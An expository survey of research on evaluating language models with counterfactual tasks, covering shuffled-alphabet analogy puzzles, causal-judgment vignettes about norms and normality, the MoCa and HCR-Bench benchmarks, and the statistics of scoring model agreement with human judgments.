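The longest argument over changed rules is about a kind of puzzle the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that there is no single correct answer. Someone could defend i j k e by arguing that the rule is to change the last letter to e. "Accuracy" in these studies therefore means giving the answer the researchers consider best.

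In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 students on these puzzles. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy, one it had acquired without being trained for it.

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in its training data. They shuffled the alphabet so that it began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and shifted letters by two places instead of one. If x y l k becomes x y l b, then t n j r should become t n j a, because b is two places after k and a is two places after r.

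GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students did about as well as they did with the ordinary alphabet. On the other two types, GPT-3 also did about as well as it did with the ordinary alphabet. These ask the solver to delete a repeated letter or to sort the letters, so every letter in the answer is already in the puzzle.

Lewis and Mitchell then first reported a more systematic comparison in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. In the fuller version, 263 people and three models attempted puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, in alphabets with 2 to 20 letters moved, and in alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% across the alphabets, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, but the models did much worse when the alphabet changed.

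This human advantage shrank as the puzzles became more complex. People scored 26.0% and GPT-4 scored 19.5% on puzzles that combined three complications, such as reversing the order, doubling the letters and inserting distracting ones. Changing the alphabet made little difference to either score on these puzzles. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) also included children, and the models again did worse than people on altered puzzles.

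Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the difficulty was counting. They argued that a solver has to work out each letter's position to see that b is two places after k in a shuffled alphabet, and that language models were known to count badly. GPT-4 correctly named the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time. It scored 21.7% on the puzzles themselves, and thinking step by step helped somewhat.

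When GPT-4 could write and run code, it did about as well as people. It used the code to look up the letters' positions without being told to. The same system scored only 22.5% when told not to run code, so the improvement came from the code.

Human-level performance was not very high, however. The 2024 preprint of the reply lists the errors GPT-4 made when it could run code. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles when the letters were one place apart and 30 of 60 when they were two places apart. On one type of puzzle, it got nine of ten wrong because it assumed the letters were one place apart and didn't run code to check. It did equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it wasn't relying on having seen Hodel and West's alphabet before.

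Lewis and Mitchell rejected the explanation. They wrote that nobody needs to know that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first, only what it means for one letter to follow another. Their comprehension check partly supports them. For letters that had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one 97% of the time.

These findings are compatible, although they come from different versions of GPT-4. A model could find the next letter when asked and still not notice that two given letters are neighbours. It would then miss the rule in the first half of the puzzle. Webb and colleagues attribute this to poor counting, but noticing how two things are related is also part of reasoning by analogy, so the two sides disagree partly about where that reasoning begins.

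Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 and people on grids of numbers with one number missing, which the solver fills in by finding the pattern. When the gap was always at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81.0% and people 71.5%. When it could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 47.7% and people scored 77.1%. Counting doesn't explain GPT-4's drop, and GPT-4 had no difficulty saying where the gap was. But the researchers had told it to give only the answer, so it couldn't work through the pattern in writing.

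### What remains of the gap

The best recent model has almost no gap left on letter-string puzzles. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 puzzles each, using one shuffled alphabet and the six puzzle types from the dispute.

| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
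| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, but even if GPT-5.4 had scored 100% on it, shuffling the letters would have lowered its score by only 0.8 points on the easier puzzles and 2.7 on the harder ones. The drop for the other models is unknown. GPT-5.4's score on the easier puzzles fell to 89.3% when it was set to reason less, so part of its success comes from working through the problem.

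No one seems to have published a rerun of all 11 of Wu and colleagues' tasks that compares recent models on both versions. The closest work is Yang, Yang and colleagues' (2025) *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, which includes the arithmetic problems among its 11 datasets. It divides each problem into four stages: identify the variables, draw how they depend on each other, find what has changed, and work out the result. At each stage, the model was given the correct answers to the earlier ones. Models were generally good at finding what had changed and less good at working out the result, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 passed the comprehension checks and still got the answers wrong.

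On the last stage of the arithmetic problems, GPT-5 scored 82.7 out of 100, o4-mini 80.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4. These are F1 scores, which combine how much of the expected answer a model gives with how much of its answer is correct, so they are hard to compare with the earlier figures. Yang and colleagues also report no base-10 score for comparison. GPT-4 had already reached at least 86.9% accuracy in every base with 16 examples, so it would be surprising if GPT-5 were really worse at adding.

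Two other studies do compare the usual and changed versions. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), models answered the same questions about a database before and after some of its facts had changed. GPT-5.4-Mini's score didn't drop on questions that only required looking up one value, but it dropped 10.1 points on questions that took more reasoning and 18.9 points on the most complex ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but the gaps didn't disappear. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that two small models' scores fell much further, from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0%, when the rules contradicted what the models had learned.

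The gap found in 2023 has nearly closed for the best model on letter strings, but it persists in smaller models and on longer problems. For most of Wu and colleagues' tasks, nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether it has closed.

### When the results bear on human-likeness

A changed-rule task mainly tests whether a skill transfers. If a model gets base-9 sums right, it can add in base 9, but we can't tell from this whether it adds the way people do. Wu and colleagues didn't test people. They expected that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time, but might do worse in a hurry.

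Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) note in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that people's beliefs also affect their reasoning. GPT-4's fall in accuracy from 98.8% to 82.7% on arguments with unbelievable premises might therefore be human-like, but researchers would have to give people the same arguments to find out.

The human baseline also depends on who takes part. Hodel and West's students did well with the shuffled alphabet and two-place steps, but Long and colleagues report that the online participants in Webb and colleagues' study averaged only 51.5% on such puzzles. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3%, far above that average, so it is a poor model of how those participants perform.

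Errors can be more informative than accuracy here. Suppose a puzzle uses the shuffled alphabet and changes x k l y w to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters, which turns h r q a j into j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and it gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 38% of GPT-4's errors with code followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. The similarity is suggestive, but the model and the people solved different sets of puzzles, and similar percentages don't show that they made the same mistakes. A better test would give both the same puzzles and check whether the ones that mislead people also mislead the model.

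Base-9 addition would suit such a test because slipping back into base 10 produces a recognisable wrong answer. For 27 + 35 that answer is 62, whereas 64 would be some other mistake. Testers could count both kinds of error in people and models, with and without time pressure. They should also limit the comprehension check to questions on which the two rules give different answers, so that nobody can pass half of it by ignoring the instruction.

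Matching people on all of these tasks would not show that a model can judge what would have happened otherwise. In a base-9 sum, the model is given the new rule and only has to apply it, so it skips abduction, the step of inferring the background from the facts. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) used computer programs to test how much that step matters. Reasoning models such as o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect when they only had to apply a change, but scored less than half when they first had to infer the background.

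## Testing models on causal stories that people have judged

The question of which event was "the" cause of an accident usually has no provable answer, so researchers have to ask people. Psychologists have done this for decades, mostly with vignettes, short stories in which one or a few features vary while the rest stays fixed. Their results give testers human answers to compare with a model's and a list of the features that affect people's judgments.

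### The professor and the pens

One of the best-known vignettes comes from Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens anyway, despite her reminders. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist has to write down an important message, but no pens are left.

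People tend to say that Professor Smith caused the problem. Yet both the professor's action and the assistant's pass the but-for test, since either pen would have been enough to take the message. When a later study changed the story so that professors were also allowed to take pens, people were less inclined to name the professor as the cause.

*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reviews this and related findings. It distinguishes prescriptive norms, about what ought to happen, from statistical norms, about what usually happens. In stories like this one, violating either kind makes an event seem more like the cause. A forest fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a dropped match, but oxygen is always there, so people don't name it as the cause. Prescriptive norms seem to matter more when the two conflict. In a version where only assistants were allowed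 to take pens, but professors always took them and assistants never did, people still tended to name the professor.

The normality of the *other* event also matters. Suppose Alex wins a game if his coin lands heads and his dice total more than 2, and both happen. If the dice instead have to total more than 11, and he rolls a 12, people are less inclined to say he won because of the coin, even though it landed heads in both games. This effect is called supersession.

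### Necessity and sufficiency

Icard and colleagues explain these effects by supposing that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives, and that normal events come to mind more readily than abnormal ones. The process has four steps:

1. Imagine the situation again, either with the event or without it. The more normal the event is, the more often the imagined situation includes it.
2. If the event is absent, keep the other event as it was and check whether the outcome fails to happen. This tests whether the event was necessary.
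3. If the event is present, let the other event happen or not, depending on how normal it is, and check whether the outcome still happens. This tests whether the event was sufficient.
4. Repeat, and take the share of checks that succeed as the event's causal strength.

Let *p* be the probability of imagining the event in question, and *q* the probability of imagining the other event. With enough repetitions,

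strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

If the outcome needs both events, removing one always prevents it, so necessity is 1. Sufficiency is *q*, because the event brings about the outcome only when the other event also happens. The strength is therefore 1 − *p* + *pq*. If either event is enough, removing one changes nothing, so necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1. The strength is therefore *p*.

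Suppose that a rare event, with a probability of 0.1, and a common one, with a probability of 0.9, both happen.

| | Outcome needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the rare event | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Strength of the common event | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.9 |

The first column gives the familiar result that the abnormal event is the main cause. The order reverses in the second column. Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had considered this reversal, so they tested it. They assume that it will also occur with rules, because people are also slow to imagine events that ought not to happen, even when those events are common.

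In one vignette, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same moment and set off a motion detector. Suzy is always supposed to be there, but Billy is supposed to be there only in some versions. The detector needs two people to go off in some versions and only one in others. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused it to go off. The first experiment used four vignettes about rules, with answers from 426 people in the analysis, and the second used four about unusual events, with answers from 370.

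| Event that people rated | Outcome needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| breaks no rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| is unusual | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| is not unusual | 4.58 | 4.67 |

The effect reversed in both experiments. When the detector would have gone off anyway, people thought Billy *less* of a cause if he broke a rule.

The account predicts the directions of the effects correctly but not their sizes. Suzy always behaves normally, so *q* stays at 0.9. When the detector needs both people, the formula gives Billy 0.99 if he breaks the rule and 0.91 if he doesn't, a difference of 0.08. When either person is enough, the difference is 0.8. In the experiment, the effect was larger when both were needed (2.24 points) than when either was enough (0.93). Changing the probabilities doesn't fix this, because the predicted effect when both are needed is always (1 − *q*)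 times the predicted effect when either is enough, so it can never be larger.

Icard and colleagues present their predictions as qualitative, and people's ratings needn't be proportional to causal strength. But something else may also raise the ratings given to people who break rules, whatever the causal structure, which would enlarge the ordinary effect and shrink the reversal. The two effects were closer in size, at 1.00 and 0.78, for events that were merely unusual, where there is less to disapprove of.

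### Other explanations of the norm effect

Blame is an obvious possible explanation for why people see someone who broke a rule as more of a cause. Some psychologists think that people want to blame the rule-breaker and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify it. Others think that "caused" in these questions partly means "is responsible for", in which case people are not making a mistake.

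Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, argue that blame explains why breaking a rule affects causal judgments. In one of their cases, a cat startles a pedestrian, who steps into the path of a rollerblader called Mark. People overwhelmingly say that the cat caused the collision, unless there is a rule against rollerblading on the footpath, in which case they overwhelmingly say that Mark did. In five experiments with 2,688 participants, Güver and Kneer found that breaking a rule raised causal ratings even when the rule had nothing to do with the harm or had no sensible purpose. One example of a pointless rule allows people to rollerblade on the footpath unless they are wearing a grey shirt.

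This is hard to explain on the view that people imagine the rule-breaker complying, since Mark would have hit the pedestrian even if Mark had worn a blue shirt. A defender could reply that Mark could also comply with the grey-shirt rule by staying off the footpath, and if people imagine him doing that, there is no collision.

Henne, O'Neill and colleagues found the norm effect where there was nobody to blame (*Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*). They showed 275 people videos of two balls colliding near a paddle that could block one ball's path. Before each video, participants learned that the collision, or what the paddle did, was not supposed to happen. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose what would cause it to get there. They were more likely to choose the event that broke the norm. So blame probably isn't the whole explanation, though it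 may add to the effect in stories about people.

The dispute affects how to interpret a model's answers. A model that ignores the grey-shirt rule would be less human-like than one that names Mark, but a better judge of causes if Güver and Kneer are right.

### How MoCa was made

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on 144 causal vignettes transcribed from 20 papers in this literature, including some of Icard and colleagues' vignettes. In one typical story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on without permission, and it breaks under their combined weight. When asked whether Billy caused it to break, people tend to say yes.

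Two experts labelled the stories for six factors, each of which earlier experiments had linked to people's judgments.

| Factor | Possible values | What earlier studies found |
|---|---|---|
| causal structure | outcome needs all the events, or any one is enough | changes how other factors work |
| event normality | normal or abnormal | people tend to name abnormal events |
| norm type | prescriptive or statistical | both kinds matter |
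| agent awareness | the person knows, or doesn't know, that the action breaks a norm | knowing makes someone more of a cause |
| action or omission | the person acts or fails to act | people tend to name actions |
| time | early, late or simultaneous | people often name the later event, with exceptions |

Nie and colleagues then collected 25 yes/no answers for each story from people in the US and UK. For 48 of the stories, more than 60% of participants said "yes", and for 50, fewer than 40% did. The researchers classed the other 46 as ambiguous.

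### Overall agreement

A model agreed with people on a story if its answer fell into the same class as theirs (yes, no or ambiguous). The researchers accessed the models below in 2023.

| Model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.1% |
| text-davinci-003 (a GPT-3.5 model) | 41.3% |
| text-davinci-002 (its predecessor) | 37.8% |
| Claude v1 | 36.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (the original ChatGPT model) | 35.4% |
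| GPT-2 XL | 34.4% |

These scores are very low. A program that always answered "no" would agree on 50 of the 144 stories, or 34.7%, and each score in the table has a margin of error of almost six points. Only GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 score clearly higher than that program, though text-davinci-003 does so only narrowly.

The scoring also put the chat models at a disadvantage. For the older models, the researchers could read the probability of "yes", and they counted a probability near 50% as ambiguous. The chat models gave one answer per story, which the researchers treated as certain unless it was "not sure". A chat model that never answered "not sure" would be wrong about all 46 ambiguous stories and could score at most 68%. For this reason, Nie and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups.

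A separate measure uses only the 98 clear stories. It is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen "yes" story above a randomly chosen "no" story, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.61 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.67, which suggests that GPT-4's lead in the table means little.

To see whether a different prompt would bring out more human-like judgments, the researchers first gave the two GPT-3.5 models 25 personas, such as "Jane Smith is a liberal activist". The best persona for text-davinci-003, a Republican who had got fed up with the party, raised its agreement from 41.3% to 42.7%. The worst, a woman who likes to party until sunrise, lowered it to 37.2%. This gap is weak evidence that the choice of persona matters, because it amounts to about eight stories, and some of 25 personas will do better than others by luck.

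They also had the models search for a good prompt. Each model was given five stories with people's answers and had to complete a sentence describing the person who gave them, beginning "James is a". From 200 candidates, the researchers kept the description that made the known answers most probable. For text-davinci-003 it was "trustworthy source", and agreement on the remaining stories was 40.6%, slightly lower than with no description. Five stories are very few for choosing a prompt, so a larger search might have done better.

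Misreading the stories explains some of the disagreement, at least for small models. Nie and colleagues asked four models to each explain ten answers that differed from people's. An older GPT-3 model, text-curie-001, got the facts of the story wrong in eight explanations, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude v1 in two each, and GPT-4 in none. So GPT-4 seems to have understood what happened and judged it differently from people.

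### The effect of a single factor

To find out how a model's judgments differed from people's, Nie and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect for each factor. This is the average "yes" rate for stories with a feature minus the rate for stories without it. The method comes from survey research, where researchers use it to measure how much one attribute of a product or candidate affects people's choices.

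The figures below are invented to show how it works.

| Story | Event | People saying "yes" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abnormal | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | abnormal | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | normal | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | normal | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Average, abnormal | | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Average, normal | | 45% | 35% | 45% |
| **Effect of abnormality** | | **25 points** | **60 points** | **25 points** |

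Model A's judgments shift in the same direction as people's when an event is abnormal, but they shift too much. Model B's judgments shift by exactly as much as people's, yet its answer to every story is 30 points away from theirs. A model can therefore match the effect without matching the judgments, so a test needs to report how well it matches each.

In MoCa's real data, the effect of abnormal events on people's judgments was also about 25 points. Text-davinci-003 showed a stronger effect than people or any other model. Three smaller models, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and Alpaca-7B, showed no preference for abnormal events.

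Norm type also affected the models' answers differently. People said "yes" more often when the norm in the story was prescriptive, and so did GPT-4, Claude v1 and text-davinci-002. Text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo said "yes" much more often when the norm was statistical. Text-davinci-003 is text-davinci-002 with further training on human preferences, so this training may have reversed the effect. Overall agreement rose slightly between the two models, so that score alone would not have revealed the reversal.

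MoCa also has a set of moral dilemmas, which include a counterfactual factor, whether the harm was avoidable or would have happened anyway. People often consider inevitable harm less bad. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude v1 also judged actions more permissible when the harm was inevitable, and this effect was much stronger for them than for the other models. But the story included whether the harm was inevitable, so the models didn't have to work out what would have happened.

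Text-curie-001 and Alpaca-7B matched people on the effect of norm type, but neither model's answers depended on whether an event was abnormal. It would be odd for a model's answers to depend on which kind of norm an event breaks but not on whether it breaks one. Something else about the stories with prescriptive norms may have made "yes" more likely.

### What the averages can hide

That kind of confusion is possible because the stories are not random combinations of factors. Suppose people say "yes" to 70% of questions about actions and 40% of questions about omissions, regardless of whether the event is normal. Suppose also that eight of ten abnormal events in a collection are actions, but only two of ten normal ones are. The average "yes" rate will be 64% for abnormal events and 46% for normal ones, so the calculation will show an 18-point effect of abnormality even though abnormality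 has no effect on people's answers.

Survey researchers avoid this by assigning attributes at random. Nie and colleagues argue that drawing stories from many papers with different aims should have a similar effect, but they acknowledge that their estimates may be biased. I expect some bias, because psychologists who study omissions write many stories about omissions.

Some comparisons also rest on very few cases. Only 21 of the 88 passages that the experts labelled for norm type had the less common value, as did about nine of the 67 labelled for time. The human effects may also be inflated, because the researchers tried to choose pairs of stories for which the original experiments had found a significant change in people's judgments. A model that reacts less than people do to these pairs might still match people on stories chosen without regard to the result.

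A more basic problem is that averaging cancels out opposite effects. Real ratings from Icard and colleagues' experiment on unusual events show this.

| | Outcome needs both | Either is enough | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event is unusual | 5.58 | 3.89 | 4.74 |
| Event is not unusual | 4.58 | 4.67 | 4.63 |
| **Effect** | **+1.00** | **−0.78** | **+0.11** |

Whether an event is unusual affects people's judgments in both kinds of story, but the effects largely cancel out when averaged, and Icard and colleagues found no significant overall effect. A model that ignored normality completely would have an average effect of zero, so it would look almost perfectly human on this measure.

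The average also depends on the mixture of stories. In the experiment on rules, the effect was +2.24 when the outcome needed both events and −0.93 when either was enough. An even mixture gives an average of about +0.66, but if 29% of the stories are of the first kind, the average is almost zero. MoCa's 25-point figure therefore depends on its collection of stories as well as the people who judged them.

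### Newer models

*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on stories of the same type. Its benchmark, HCR-Bench, starts from 133 stories in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult test questions. The correct answer for each story is the one most people gave. The researchers added 30 new questions about these stories and had GPT-4o rewrite the resulting items in new settings, for a total of 1,093 items.

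In one item, Janet is responsible for oiling a factory's machines and forgets. Kate, who works in human resources, knows how to oil the machines and notices that Janet hasn't, but it isn't her job and she does nothing. A machine breaks down. The expected answer is that Kate's inaction was a cause. Her position is like the Queen's in the flower story, except that Kate knew about the problem and could easily have fixed it.

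The table shows how often models gave the expected answer, first from the story alone and then with a procedure based on theories of causation and findings from psychology.

| Model | Story alone | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |
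| QwQ-32B | 55.0% | 67.2% |

Always answering "yes" would score 53.8%. When models were given only the story, Qwen2.5-72B was the only newer one to beat GPT-4, scoring 64.9%, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, did worst. Four people who tried 100 of the items averaged only 65.75%, because individuals often disagree with the majority.

The procedure has the model list the events, decide whether each was necessary, sufficient, intended or a norm violation, and then combine these features by fixed rules. Most of the gain came from the rules. When DeepSeek-R1 identified the features but had no rules for combining them, it scored 58.9%, hardly better than before. GPT-4o scored 58.5%. This fits a result from MoCa, where text-davinci-002 labelled the causal factors in marked passages correctly 85.5% of the time but agreed with people on only 37.8% of the stories. Models may recognise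 the features that matter to people without giving them the same weight as people do.

However, Zhang and colleagues also used their rules to check the items that GPT-4o had rewritten, and the rules gave the expected answer for all of them. A model that follows the rules is therefore using a method already known to give the expected answer on most of the items. GPT-4o's score also rose from 54.9% to 70.5% on BIG-Bench Hard's original causal questions, so this doesn't explain all of the improvement.

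One of the procedure's rules also conflicts with the human data. When either of two simultaneous events would have been enough to produce the outcome, the procedure picks the one that carries more responsibility, based on norm violations and intentions. In the motion-detector story, it would pick Billy as the cause when he breaks the rule, but Icard and colleagues' participants gave him a lower rating in such cases.

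Zhang and colleagues report accuracy but don't compare how much each factor affects models and people, so their results can't show whether newer models still weigh norms differently. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* covers more than 20 models, but its questions ask for probabilities instead of causes.

### A crossed design

A tester can separate the factors by writing a version of the same story for each combination of them. Two events, each normal or abnormal, and two causal structures make eight versions. The necessity-sufficiency account predicts a different pattern for each structure, again using probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

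| Event in the question | Other event | Outcome needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| abnormal | normal | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| abnormal | abnormal | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| normal | normal | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| normal | abnormal | 0.19 | 0.9 |

Every combination appears equally often, so abnormal events aren't mostly actions or mostly from stories with one structure. The design also records which event the question is about. This matters because a story can contain one normal and one abnormal event, as the merry-go-round story does. Asking about Suzy instead of Billy should then change the answer.

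In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) used the four versions in which the outcome requires both events. The table implies that breaking a norm should make little difference when the other event is normal (0.99 versus 0.91) and a large difference when the other event is abnormal (0.91 versus 0.19). They expected the real difference to be small, so they recruited 1,000 people for an experiment on moral norms and 3,000 for one on how organs and machines ought to work. They found the predicted pattern in both experiments.

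MoCa's 25 answers per story would be too few for this. When about half of 25 people say "yes", the standard error is 10 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such stories is 14. Testers can ask more people or combine results from many vignettes. Using several vignettes also reduces the risk that a result comes from a quirk of one story, a weakness that Henne and colleagues see in most earlier studies of the norm effect.

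The model should also answer questions about the facts of the story. Icard and colleagues asked participants who was supposed to be in the room and how many people it took to set off the detector, and excluded anyone who got either question wrong. That removed 54 of 480 people from one experiment and 110 of 480 from the other. The second question, which tests causal structure, is especially important for models. Text-davinci-002 identified the causal structure in MoCa's passages only 74.7% of the time, when always choosing the more common structure would have scored 67.3%. If a model misreads the story and treats the detector as needing two people, its judgments about Billy will reflect that mistake, and it will seem to lack the human reversal.

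With those checks in place, the eight versions can distinguish models that MoCa's averages can't. A model that ignores norms will give Billy the same rating whether or not he breaks the rule. A model that always blames the rule-breaker will rate Billy higher when he breaks the rule, whether the detector needs two people or only one. Its ratings would match people's in a collection made up mostly of stories like the one about the pens. A model that shares people's judgments will rate Billy higher for breaking the rule when the detector needs two people, and lower when one is enough.

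## Scoring agreement when people disagree with each other

People often disagree about what caused an outcome, so it isn't obvious what it means for a model to agree with them. Most tests count how often the model gives the majority's answer. The causal judgement task in BIG-Bench Hard, for example, has 187 short stories, each with a yes/no question. The correct answer is the one most people gave in a published experiment.

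*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reprints a story in which a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire isn't, but one day both do. The task asks how "a typical person" would answer questions about such stories, yet Zhang and colleagues report that people average only 69.6%, with the best person scoring 100%.

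The total also combines 141 questions about causes with 46 about whether someone did something intentionally. GPT-4o answered 85.2% of the questions about intentions correctly but only 54.9% of those about causes, so its overall score of 62.4% overstates its accuracy on causal questions.

### Why people score so low

Suppose a test has three stories, and 52%, 70% and 96% of people answer "yes" to them. If the majority answer counts as correct, "yes" is correct for all three. A randomly chosen person then scores 73% on average, the mean of the three percentages, while a model that always gives the majority answer scores 100%.

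Across these stories, that model gives the same answer as a randomly chosen person 73% of the time, while two randomly chosen people give the same answer 67% of the time. Yet the model doesn't resemble people, because it treats the story that splits them almost evenly exactly like the one on which they nearly all agree.

So a model that beats the human average has not necessarily become better than people at judging causes, or more like them. With Zhang and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4 scored 75.5% on the BIG-Bench Hard task, more than the average person, but it still disagreed with the majority on about a quarter of the questions.

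Scores for the best current models are hard to find. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models had passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole, and that publications on new models no longer included that benchmark. The latest scores on the causal task come from *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues, 2026), which tested only small models. Answering directly, GPT-4.1-nano scored 61.5%, Llama 3.2 3B 52.4% and Qwen2.5 3B 49.2%.

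The Qwen model answered "yes" to 9.3% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and to 7.8% of the others, so it answered "no" almost regardless of the story. A program that always answered "no" would score 48.1%.

### What each score rewards

A tester can also compare the percentage of people who say "yes" with the probability that the model assigns to "yes". The table shows four scores for each of six imaginary models that read the three stories above.

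| Model's probability of "yes" | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Cross-entropy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, 70%, 96% (same as people) | 100% | 0 points | 0.49 | 1 |
| 48%, 66%, 92% | 67% | 4 points | 0.50 | 1 |
| 80%, 90%, 99% | 100% | 17 points | 0.62 | 1 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | no answer | 23 points | 0.69 | undefined |
| 99%, 99%, 99% | 100% | 26 points | 1.27 | undefined |
| 2%, 3%, 4% | 0% | 70 points | 2.53 | 1 |

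Accuracy depends only on whether the model's probability is on the same side of 50% as the human percentage. The model that answers 99% every time therefore gets full marks, while the model that answers 48%, 66% and 92% is marked wrong on the first story, even though its answers are never more than four points from the human percentages.

Mean absolute error is the average gap between the model's percentages and people's, so it penalises that overconfidence. Cross-entropy does too, and it is especially harsh on confident mistakes. If *h* is the share of people who say "yes" and *m* is the model's probability of "yes", the cross-entropy for a story is

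−*h* × ln(*m*) − (1 − *h*) × ln(1 − *m*)

Lower cross-entropy is better, but the lowest possible average for these stories is 0.49, because even a model that matches the human percentages exactly can't predict which people will say "yes". If a model gives "yes" a probability of 100% and even one person says "no", its cross-entropy is infinite, so the table uses 99% instead.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the stories. The last model rates causation very low in every story, but it puts the stories in the same order as people do, so it scores a perfect 1. The measure is therefore useful when people and models use a scale differently, as they may in the probability judgments that the next section covers, but it is a poor measure of whether a model would give the same verdict as people.

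The area under the curve, which the previous section used for MoCa's clear stories, also depends only on order. It compares "yes" stories with "no" stories, so it is undefined here because the majority answered "yes" for every story.

Nie and colleagues reported four scores for MoCa, and which model is best depends on the score. GPT-4 had the highest agreement, and text-davinci-003 had the largest area under the curve. Alpaca-7B, a much smaller model, had the lowest mean absolute error (0.28) and cross-entropy (0.65), even though its area under the curve was 0.51, about chance. It probably did well on those two scores because its probabilities stayed away from the extremes. GPT-4's cross-entropy was 1.89, much worse than the 0.69 a model would get by answering 50% to everything, at least partly because each of GPT-4's answers was counted as certain.

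Changing the score can also reverse which of two prompts ranks higher. Nie and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 25 personas, and the persona with the lowest agreement scored better than the persona with the highest agreement on all three other measures. Choosing a prompt by its agreement score can therefore make the model's probabilities less like people's.

Experiments with rating scales also need to compare the distributions of ratings, because very different sets of ratings can have the same average. Suppose half of a group rates a cause 1 out of 7 and the other half rates it 7. The average is 4, so a model that always answers 4 matches it exactly, even though nobody in the group answered 4. One common measure of the distance between two distributions is how far the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one set into the other, which is three points here. With yes/no answers,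 the distance is the gap between the two percentages of yes answers.

### How much 25 answers can tell

The human percentages come from samples, but none of these scores account for sampling error. If a proportion *p* of all people would say "yes" and *n* people answer, the standard error of the measured proportion is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 25 people and *p* = 0.5, this is the 10 percentage points mentioned earlier. Halving the error requires four times as many people.

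This is a serious problem for MoCa's three classes. MoCa classes a story as "yes" if at least 16 of 25 people answer "yes". If 65% of the wider population would answer "yes", a sample of 25 will still have 15 or fewer "yes" answers about 37% of the time, and the story will be classed as ambiguous or even "no". A story that splits the population evenly will be classed as "yes" or "no" about 23% of the time.

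Kazemi and colleagues' replacement for the BIG-Bench Hard task, which uses 142 of MoCa's stories and keeps the "ambiguous" class, has such a borderline case. In one version of the motion-detector story, Suzy and Billy are both supposed to be there, and either of them is enough to set off the detector. Fifteen people said that Billy caused it to go off and ten said that he didn't, so the researchers changed the expected answer from "yes" to "ambiguous". One more "yes" would have left the expected answer unchanged. With only 25 answers, the true share of people who would say "yes" could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%.

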